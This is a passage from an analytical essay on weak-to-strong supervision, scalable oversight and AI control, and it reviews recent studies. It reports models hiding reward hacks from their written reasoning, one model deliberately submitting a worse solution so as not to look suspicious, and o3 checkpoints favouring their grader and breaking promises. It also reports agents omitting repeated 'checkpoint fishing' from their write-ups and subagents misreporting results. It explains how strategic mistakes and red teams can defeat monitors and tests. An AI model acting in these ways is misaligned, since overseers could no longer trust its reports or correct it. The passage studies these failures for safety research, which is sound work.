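Answers that looked right earned more reward, so training made them more common. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, and it need not have aimed to. The judges were no less capable than before, but the answers had become harder to judge, so measuring the judges' accuracy before training would have overestimated their accuracy afterwards. The time limit probably made the judges easier to mislead.

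In October 2026, Google described a case where training changed what a model wrote about its behaviour more than it changed the behaviour itself. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts such as satisfying the grader without solving the problem, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before giving its answer.

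*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

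A rough calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A supervisor who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would see the number fall by about a tenth, while the total rose by a quarter and the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

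In a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the written reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacks in the affected run. That run was small and did not produce any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

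For Leike's argument to hold, the label has to concern the behaviour that people care about and stay accurate as the model's output changes. A classifier could have been right every time about whether the reasoning mentioned a hack, and training against it would still have taught the model to stop mentioning hacks.

As a partial answer, Leike suggests testing judges both on flaws that people have planted and on flaws added by models trained to make them as subtle and severe as possible. A judge that withstands this attack has passed a much harder test than one that scores 95% on ordinary replies. But the method finds only the weaknesses that the attacking model discovers, and a main model with more training or ability might find others.

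How much this matters also depends on how developers use the classifier. Leike expects them to use classifiers to monitor deployed systems as well as to supply rewards. If a monitor's verdicts never feed back into training, training doesn't push the system towards the monitor's mistakes. Results from classification experiments should therefore carry over better to monitoring than to supplying rewards, unless the system deliberately evades the monitor. Developers would lose some of this advantage if they kept retraining a system until the monitor stopped flagging it.

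### Students that write their own answers

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* criticizes earlier studies for relying on yes/no classification instead of practical alignment tasks. It found weak-to-strong generalization in all three areas in its title. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to subjects such as film reviews and school science. But a more practical subject doesn't necessarily make the task more open-ended, since whether a comment is toxic is also a yes/no question.

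Other studies have students generate their own text but still score it against an answer key. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, students write out solutions to mathematics problems, and a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the key. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* uses grade-school problems that researchers can score the same way. These tasks are harder than choosing between two labels, but researchers still learn little from them about output with no single right answer, such as a plan or advice.

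A correct final answer can also conceal bad reasoning. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) consider this especially dangerous in biology, where a model might invent a plausible mechanism, guess the right result and lead researchers to investigate a mechanism that doesn't exist. They therefore train a process reward model, which scores each step of an argument instead of only its conclusion.

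Their questions ask, for example, whether reducing the activity of one gene in a type of human cell changes the activity of another. A small model writes the reasoning, and Chan and colleagues label each step in two ways:

- **AI judges.** A language model says whether the step is correct. It does this three times, with different amounts of background information.
- **Completed attempts.** Other models continue the argument from that step several times. The step counts as correct if at least half of the attempts reach the right final answer.

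A majority vote then gives each step a single label. Because many of these labels are wrong, the method estimates which ones to trust by checking whether the sources agree about a step and about the 20 steps most similar to it. It uses this information to choose a balanced set of training examples and to ignore some of the less useful labels. Chan and colleagues report competitive results with fewer labelled steps.

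This puts Leike's reduction into practice by turning a long argument into a series of yes/no judgements. It also gives the main model much more information than a single verdict would. But all the labels depend on the known answer to the original question. The AI judges see that answer when they assess a step, and the completed attempts count as successes only if they reach it.

The second method can also reward a useless step. If a question has two possible answers, a model that ignores the step and guesses will still be right about half the time, which is close to the threshold for calling the step correct. Comparing several sources of labels should catch some of these errors, though the sources could share a mistake.

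If nobody knew the answer to a question, the completed attempts would provide no labels. The AI judges could still give verdicts, but without the answer that Chan and colleagues supplied, and nobody could use the final answer to check whether those verdicts had become less reliable.

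## Models that act strategically towards their supervisor

The argument from analogy also assumes that the strong model does not act strategically. A model acts strategically when its answers depend on how it expects its supervisor to react, for instance if it reports a bug only when it expects someone to check. Ordinary training can produce misleading answers without such a strategy, because it rewards convincing mistakes. A strategic model creates a further problem because it may behave differently during the experiment than afterwards.

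### Three causes of a low score

Imagine a safety checker that finds only 60% of the security bugs in a set of programs. The score could have any of these causes:

| Why the checker misses bugs | What would help |
|---|---|
| It doesn't know enough to recognise them | More training on programs and security |
| It could recognise them, but its training has not drawn out that ability | Better labels or a better elicitation method |
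| It recognises them and withholds what it knows | Finding out what its answers depend on |

Researchers can sometimes rule out ignorance as the cause of a model's low score. If ten correctly labelled examples raise the score to 90%, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already, because ten examples are too few to teach it. But the examples may have just made the task clearer, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had deliberately underperformed.

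The strong ceiling, the model's score after training on correct labels, may also understate what the model can do. Suppose the model could find 95% of the bugs but withholds some of them even after that training, so its ceiling is only 80%. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the student scores 80%, the PGR is 1, even though the student has closed only 20 of the 35 points between the supervisor's score and the model's actual ability, or 57% of the gap.

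The standard weak-to-strong experiment gives a model almost no opportunity or reason to withhold anything. Burns and colleagues finetuned models that had only learned to predict text, training them to match labels on film reviews and similar questions. The student produces a single label without reasoning first. The review contains no information about the supervisor, and a wrong label has no further consequences. To mislabel a review on purpose, the student would need a goal that the mistake could serve, and neither stage of training gives it an obvious one. These experiments therefore don't test the premise, whatever the PGR.

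Developers now train their most capable models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, often on long tasks that a program grades. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented when it released Claude Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious, so its score did not reflect its ability.

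### Would solving elicitation solve deception?

Weak-to-strong methods try to draw out ability that a model already has, so it isn't obvious that they would help with a model that hides its ability. Leike took up this objection in his 2024 talk. He considered whether researchers should worry only about deception, since a poorly elicited model may just be lazy, whereas a deceptive one might slip security flaws into its work. He replied that solving elicitation would also solve much of the problem of deception, or at least help a lot, though he called this a "bold claim" and invited the audience to disagree.

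One of his arguments is that better elicitation would improve supervision, because developers use models both to score other models during training and to watch them after release. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor that uses its full ability should catch an agent of similar size.

Detection may well be easier when an agent leaks a password, but this is less clear for one subtle flaw in a million lines of code. The monitor also has to be honest. A monitor as capable as the agent may well come from the same pretrained model and have had similar training, so whatever made the agent strategic could have affected the monitor too. The developer could use a smaller model that it trusts more, but that monitor would be weaker than the agent, so Leike's argument would no longer apply.

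Leike also argues that a model that puts all its ability into a task has none left for plotting. He concedes that a model could behave well on most tasks and turn against its developers only in very rare cases, but says it would still have to spend some capacity on every task deciding whether to do so.

That effect might be too small to measure. If it lowered a model's accuracy from 85% to 84.9%, researchers would need about two million questions for each score to detect the difference reliably. They would also need to know that the model could score 85%.

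Finally, Leike argues that researchers could elicit deception itself. They could train a copy of the model to lie or to insert subtle security flaws, see whether their defences catch it, and improve the defences if they don't. With this approach, developers don't have to know whether the original model is deceptive, only how much it could get away with if it were. But if the copy inserts only clumsy flaws, it may lack the skill, need better training or be holding back, so its poor performance is as ambiguous as the safety checker's.

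All these arguments require developers to know when a model is using its full ability. Training on correct labels is a reasonable way to find out if the model never withholds anything, but the ceiling it gives could be too low for a model that might. Leike's claim is therefore least secure for the models where it is most needed.

### Mistakes the supervisor would miss

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for deception in a weak-to-strong experiment. They worried that a strong student might behave well on questions its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. To give the student a reason to misbehave, they added a goal that conflicted with the supervisor's.

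Yang and colleagues trained a small supervisor model on 4,000 pairs of replies to pick the less harmful one, then used it to label another 4,000 pairs for the student. In one version of the experiment, whenever the student already preferred the more harmful reply, training also rewarded it for strengthening that preference. In another, the student also learned from 4,000 pairs in which people had chosen the more helpful reply, which is sometimes the more harmful one. They compared each student with one trained only on the supervisor's labels.

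They counted a question as known to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. They then looked at the mistakes that appeared only when the student had a conflicting goal:

deception score = new mistakes on questions that the student knows and the supervisor doesn't / all new mistakes

The scores were around 0.2 or higher, sometimes exceeding 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor, and they rose as the gap in ability widened. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when the student learned only which reply the supervisor preferred, and not how confident the supervisor was. They conclude that stronger models are more inclined to deceive weaker ones.

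However, the deception score depends only on where the mistakes fall, not on why the student made them, and there is a simpler explanation than strategy. A supervisor's labels are less confident and more often wrong on questions it doesn't know, so the student probably learns a weaker preference on those questions. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on questions the supervisor knows and 0.55 on the others. If a conflicting goal lowers every probability by 0.1, the student will still be right on the questions the supervisor knows, at 0.8, but wrong on the others, at 0.45. All the new mistakes will be ones the supervisor would miss, even though the student has no strategy.

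Yang and colleagues considered whether the deception score rises only because stronger students know more, which increases the share of questions that only the student knows and the supervisor doesn't. With GPT-2-XL as supervisor, the score grew faster than this share, so they attribute most of the rise to a greater tendency to deceive. But the score could grow somewhat faster than the share even without deception. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know half of the questions, and all the new mistakes fall evenly across that half. If a weaker student knows 20% of those questions and a stronger one knows 60%, the share grows from 10% to 30% of all questions, while the deception score rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

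The simpler explanation also fits the results of the two remedies that Yang and colleagues tried. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident didn't reduce the score, which they found puzzling. But this filtering removes most of the questions that the supervisor can't answer reliably, so the student's answers to them would remain easy to change. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model did lower the score. The intermediate model can answer more questions than the supervisor, so it leaves fewer with poor labels.

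Yang and colleagues also looked for spontaneous deception by comparing students trained only on weak labels with students trained on correct labels. They found a similar pattern but acknowledge that they can't fully separate deception from the effect of bad labels. The same doubt applies to their main results. Still, the experiment shows that a second goal can do damage where a weak supervisor is least likely to notice, which is worrying even if the student doesn't intend to deceive.

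### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's behaviour depends on what it expects to be rewarded. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a set of software tests.

A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers can't tell them apart by a high score, and further training on the same tasks creates no pressure for either to change. To distinguish them, researchers have to use tasks where the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

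Stating the conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise it as a test. One model said it would follow the users' preference because graders would reward that choice, so its apparent loyalty had nothing to do with the users.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by finetuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader and another party wanted, but not how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate an example. The method has three steps:

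1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one option and the other party prefers the opposite.
2. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they choose the option.

Naming two parties is important because, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models assumed that others wanted the same thing. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

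Most of the tests used harmless matters of style, such as whether to write text in single or double quotation marks. The researchers measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the option) − logit(rate when the other party wants it)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

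To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. A bias in the method could also explain this result, but a constant bias would not explain a gap that grows with more training.

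They found that kind of growth in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They tested four versions saved during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, which should have widened those gaps too.

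The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less consistent on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and on ordinary programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues don't know why it varied. Some tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may recall the documents less often while doing them.

They also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

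| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had already broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its promise, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. On a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify a report to regulators, beliefs about the grader again had a much larger effect on the late version than on the early one.

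A test of honesty could therefore be very misleading. If the late version believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it would pass 91% of the time, and people might conclude that it was honest. But they would have learned little about how it would behave if it believed that the grader rewarded something else, or that nobody was grading it.

Training that rewards cheating seems to increase the effect. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in software tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

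Reading a model's reasoning would not reveal all of this behaviour. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so in at least some transcripts they must have taken such actions without mentioning the grader.

These results come from unfinished versions of one model, and they don't show how the released o3 behaves. Reward-seeking also doesn't mean that a model is hostile. A model may seek approval for its own sake or because approval protects some other aim, and the method can't tell which. But the premise requires that the model not act strategically at all, and the late version clearly did on some tasks.

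Reward-seeking would matter in weak-to-strong training even if the student had no hidden aim. The weak supervisor grades the student, so a reward-seeking student would act like a human simulator and predict the supervisor's verdict even where it could give a more accurate one. Burns and colleagues' student models had only been pretrained beforehand, so they may have been less prone to this than a student that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

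### When a model chooses its mistakes

Two models can have the same accuracy and present very different risks. Suppose each gets 1,000 out of a million decisions wrong, but one makes its mistakes at random while the other makes them only on the 1,000 decisions that matter most, such as whether to approve changes to the software that protects a hospital's records.

| | Mistakes at random | Mistakes on chosen decisions |
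|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Expected mistakes in the 1,000 most important decisions | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected mistakes in a test of 3,000 other decisions | 3 | 0 |

The more dangerous model scores higher on the test. A larger test of the same kind would not change this, because that model fails only on decisions the test leaves out.

Accuracy is a useful summary when a model is about equally likely to make a mistake on any case of the same kind. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. But this calculation assumes that the model treats test cases and real cases alike. A model that can tell them apart could pass any number of tests and still fail on important real cases.

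Deliberate mistakes also make extra checks less effective. If two checkers each miss 0.1% of harmful programs, at random and independently, both will miss only one harmful program in a million. But if the second checker is a copy of the first and both choose to ignore the same programs, the second adds no protection.

A developer therefore needs to know how often a model fails on the most damaging cases when it is trying to fail. Ansh proposes evaluating every oversight method twice, once assuming the model isn't scheming (secretly working against the people who evaluate and control it) and once assuming it is. Researchers can use ordinary sandwiching experiments and average scores for a model that isn't scheming, but for one that might be, they need tests in which something actively tries to make the method fail.

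### Planted flaws and trained opponents

The simplest such test is to plant a flaw in a model's work and check whether the judge notices it. This test can be run even when nobody can grade the original work.

Planted flaws can also help researchers tell whether a monitor failed to notice a problem or noticed it and withheld it. If a monitor catches 90% of the flaws planted in another model's work but only 40% of similar flaws in the work of a copy of itself, it evidently has the skill to find many of the flaws it missed. It still may not be withholding anything, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. To check, researchers could plant the same flaw in both sets of work or conceal which model produced each one.

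The main difficulty is making the flaws realistic. A person who inserts a bug may leave traces, such as an odd variable name or a change of style, and a judge could learn to spot the traces instead of the bug. Researchers can test for this with a surface-feature predictor like those Chen and colleagues used. If the predictor distinguishes altered from unaltered work, a good score for the judge is hard to interpret.

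Planted flaws may look natural and still differ from those a strategic model would introduce, because such a model would choose mistakes that its particular judge tends to miss. Planting bugs at random measures only how well the judge catches random mistakes. Leike suggests training a model to introduce subtle, severe flaws, which comes closer to what a strategic model would do. If a judge catches 95% of randomly planted flaws but only 40% of the trained model's, the 40% is more relevant to supervising a model that might be strategic.

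Ansh describes a fuller version in which a blue team proposes an oversight method and a red team makes copies of the strong model that try to undermine the method. The blue team then has to use those copies and show that its method still works.

This test may be too harsh on weak-to-strong methods. Some of them examine a model's internal activity, so the red team must be allowed to alter that activity to have any effect. Ansh thinks a model that schemed on its own probably wouldn't have that much control over its internals. A method that failed the test might therefore still work in practice.

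Weak-to-strong methods rely on the student generalizing from poor labels in the way people intended, but the red team builds its copies to generalize in ways people didn't intend. A commenter on Ansh's post predicts that no weak-to-strong method can look good on this test, while some scalable oversight methods will. If so, the test can't rank weak-to-strong methods, and developers would need some other reason to trust these methods with a scheming model. Ansh is unsure how developers could gain much confidence, but doesn't consider the problem fatal.

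### From today's models to much stronger ones

Researchers also disagree about how hard it will be to align systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution, debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by saying that the problem was probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

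Whichever of them is right, bad results from today's models are easier to apply to stronger models than good results are. The experiments on o3 show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues expect this to become more common as companies use more reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation. The trend comes from four versions of one model, so it could still stop or reverse, but developers can no longer assume that the problem won't arise.

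A good result would be less informative, because a much stronger model that showed no sign of reward-seeking might not seek reward, or might have recognised the invented documents as false. Højmark and colleagues searched their models' output and found no clear case of a model doubting the documents, but a more capable model might be harder to fool. Researchers would need to validate the method again on each new generation of models, for example by training versions of the new model to please a known party and checking that the method still identifies that party.

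Many experiments are also too small to find the failures that matter. Irving argues that research on debate and other forms of scalable oversight has too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that even an honest opponent cannot find. If such an argument decided one debate in a hundred, a set of 128 questions would contain about one example, and its effect on the judge's average accuracy would be indistinguishable from noise. Irving wants researchers to run more debates with human participants and to build datasets designed to test for these arguments.

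## Long tasks whose outcomes cannot be checked

The last premise of the argument from analogy is that someone can find out whether the supervision worked. Experimenters can because they have an answer key, but people supervising a superhuman system often won't have one. Benchmarks can still reproduce some of the reasons an outcome can be hard to check.

### Four obstacles to checking

| Obstacle | Example | What a classification benchmark could include |
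|---|---|---|
| The task is long | Rewriting a large program in another language | Records of finished rewrites, labelled by whether the new program passes its tests |
| The result arrives late | Choosing a research direction for the next ten years | Old choices whose results people now know |
| People have no agreed criterion of success | Deciding which of two eulogies is better | People's preferences, but no label that is right whatever people prefer |
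| People's judgement is systematically wrong | Deciding in 1880 whether light needs a medium to travel through | Only questions on which someone has since found the mistake |

A task can have one of these obstacles without the others. A formal proof may have thousands of steps, but a computer can check it. A one-line question about a drug's effects may take twenty years to answer. Two people can disagree about a eulogy without either being wrong.

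Systematic error is the hardest obstacle to build into a test, because agreement among experts doesn't reveal it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travelled through an invisible "aether". A benchmark from 1880 on this question would probably have had consistent labels, and a model that correctly rejected the aether would have lost points.

A missing criterion is often easier to deal with, because graders can score work if they know what they want from it, even if another organisation would want something else. Epoch AI, a research group, graded models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65% on a rubric based on the standards Epoch expects of people.

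Deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release can involve all four obstacles. The record of its behaviour is long, harm may appear years later, experts disagree about how much evidence is enough, and they may share a mistaken idea of how such systems work.

### When a task has hundreds of steps

Benchmarks can include long tasks, but accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to accuracy on the whole task. Suppose a supervisor judges each of 500 steps correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. On average it misjudges five steps, and its chance of judging all 500 correctly is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to be right 99.998% of the time, or make about one mistake in 50,000 steps.

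The result is much different if the errors cluster. Suppose another supervisor judges every step correctly in nine tasks out of ten but misjudges a tenth of the steps in the remaining one. Its average accuracy is also 99%, yet it completes 90% of tasks without a mistake and makes about 50 mistakes in each of the others. Researchers therefore have to score whole tasks as well as steps. They also need to know which mistakes matter. If only one misjudgement in a hundred has serious consequences, even the supervisor with independent errors has a 95% chance of avoiding a serious one in a task.

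Length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

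Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that METR's update includes tasks that, according to Newsroom America, are estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, so the length of a task becomes partly a guess. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, such as designing evaluations, which METR's staff had to grade themselves.

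Work inside companies may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of task length with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough because the companies and the benchmarks measure different kinds of work.

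### Fuzzy tasks that people judge badly

The most detailed argument about work that people judge badly is in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The paper examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on making later systems safe. The agents and human researchers study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming and ask whether the estimate could still be badly wrong.

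They adopt Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, but people may still judge it well. Almost anyone can recognise a bus in a picture, for example, though few people could define exactly what makes something look like one. In a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgement is also systematically flawed.

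By these definitions, chess puzzles are crisp, and deciding whether a film review is positive is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Reward modelling is closer to the tasks that are hard to supervise, since raters may share a bias, but it also treats the raters' choices as the correct answers.

Bowkis and colleagues think two hard-to-supervise tasks are especially important in assessing an AI system. One is deciding what a measurement shows. Developers can't safely give a powerful system a chance to cause serious harm just to see what it does, so they measure proxies, such as its answers on honesty tests or signals inside its network. Even if the score on an honesty test is clear, developers must still judge how much it reveals about the system's behaviour outside the test.

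The other task is combining evidence from many studies, each of which may be correct on its own terms.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that the next model isn't scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all depend on the same framework for understanding AI behaviour and that framework is wrong, the risk is much higher than it looks.

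Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a model is scheming. If the studies' shared assumption is true, each study always gives a reassuring result for a safe model, and does so half the time for a scheming one. But if the assumption is false, every study gives a reassuring result, even for a scheming model.

| Reassuring studies | Remaining chance of scheming |
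|---|---|
| One, with a sound assumption | 33% |
| Ten independent studies, with sound assumptions | 0.1% |
| Ten that share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 9.2% |
| A hundred that share the same assumption | 9.1% |
| Ten that share it, plus one sound study that doesn't depend on it | 4.8% |

Someone who treated the ten related studies as independent would underestimate the risk about ninetyfold. Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, whereas one study that doesn't rely on the assumption would roughly halve it.

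Averages of measurements behave similarly. If ten studies give equally precise estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the average is about as informative as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 1.1 independent estimates.

In practice, nobody knows the correlations. AI agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two papers do, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that relied on this being impossible would fail at the same time. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them.

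METR had a related problem when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily interpret it themselves.

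### Why nobody might notice

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but in most sciences later work corrects them. For example, Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give up the aether. An overconfident safety assessment is more dangerous, because a developer might deploy a harmful system before anyone discovered the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss, even if no agent intends to deceive. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents can produce far more work than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may rely on concepts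 that people can't follow.

Two remedies correspond to the two families of experiments described earlier. The first is generalization. Developers would train an agent on a task they can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope it became good at one they can't, such as designing a test that reveals whether a model is honest. Although the two tasks look similar, an agent could become excellent at predicting the results of flawed tests without learning to design a good one. To validate the training task, developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts how models generalize or a way to evaluate the real task. The experiments with answer keys don't yet provide such a theory, and developers can't evaluate the real task.

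The second is scalable oversight, which could break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with this. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, so breaking up the problem helps only if people judge these questions better than the original one. Second, the answers have to be combined. This is straightforward in debate, where a claim can break down into a chain of deductions. But in a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that combines them satisfactorily.

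One proposal for reducing the amount of evidence is to have an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and to score it by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People would have less to read, but the first agent would still earn points for a mistaken conclusion in the original research if the second agent predicted it.

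### Objections to the argument

It is hard to say which current tasks belong in the hard-to-supervise category. We know that physicists misjudged the aether because later physicists corrected the mistake. If experts are systematically wrong about a question today, they presumably don't know it, so the definition is easier to apply to past cases than to present ones. Bowkis and colleagues can still point to general warning signs, such as a lack of feedback, but these don't show that a particular judgement is wrong.

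Cheap research could also make errors easier to find, because agents could repeat a study many times, change its assumptions one by one and look for conflicting results. In the example of the ten studies, a single study without the shared assumption was more useful than ninety others, which suggests that this approach could be very valuable. However, someone would first have to recognise the assumption, and agents with the same training might all overlook it.

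Alignment research does get some feedback. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' reasoning reveals their intentions or their actions are obviously deceptive. Developers can learn from small failures as long as these come before large ones and have similar causes. The evidence so far may not apply to more capable systems. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

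The claim that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones also needs direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues list plausible reasons for it but don't run an experiment comparing the two.

### AI agents as researchers

Two studies from 2026 provide some evidence about the errors agents make in long research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method. The target was a method humans had recently invented, which neither model had seen and which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

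On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and some of its gains fell outside the task. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for both. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups gave a better impression. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look good. If the scores of such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The agents' records show that both recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also presented methods based on existing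 work as new.

The researchers could correct the scores because they had the full records and a measurable target. They could not check originality from the scores alone. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did best, but Owen and Bye believe it mostly relied on its memory of the published invention, which was probably in its training data and which it did not mention. A supervisor who saw only the result might have credited the model with a discovery.

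In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, chosen because the answers could not be scored automatically. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

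They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they abandoned those ideas after small, poorly chosen tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

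AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, so these errors were not especially alien. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Some subagents misreported their results, but the main agent caught all five cases found before the final drafts.

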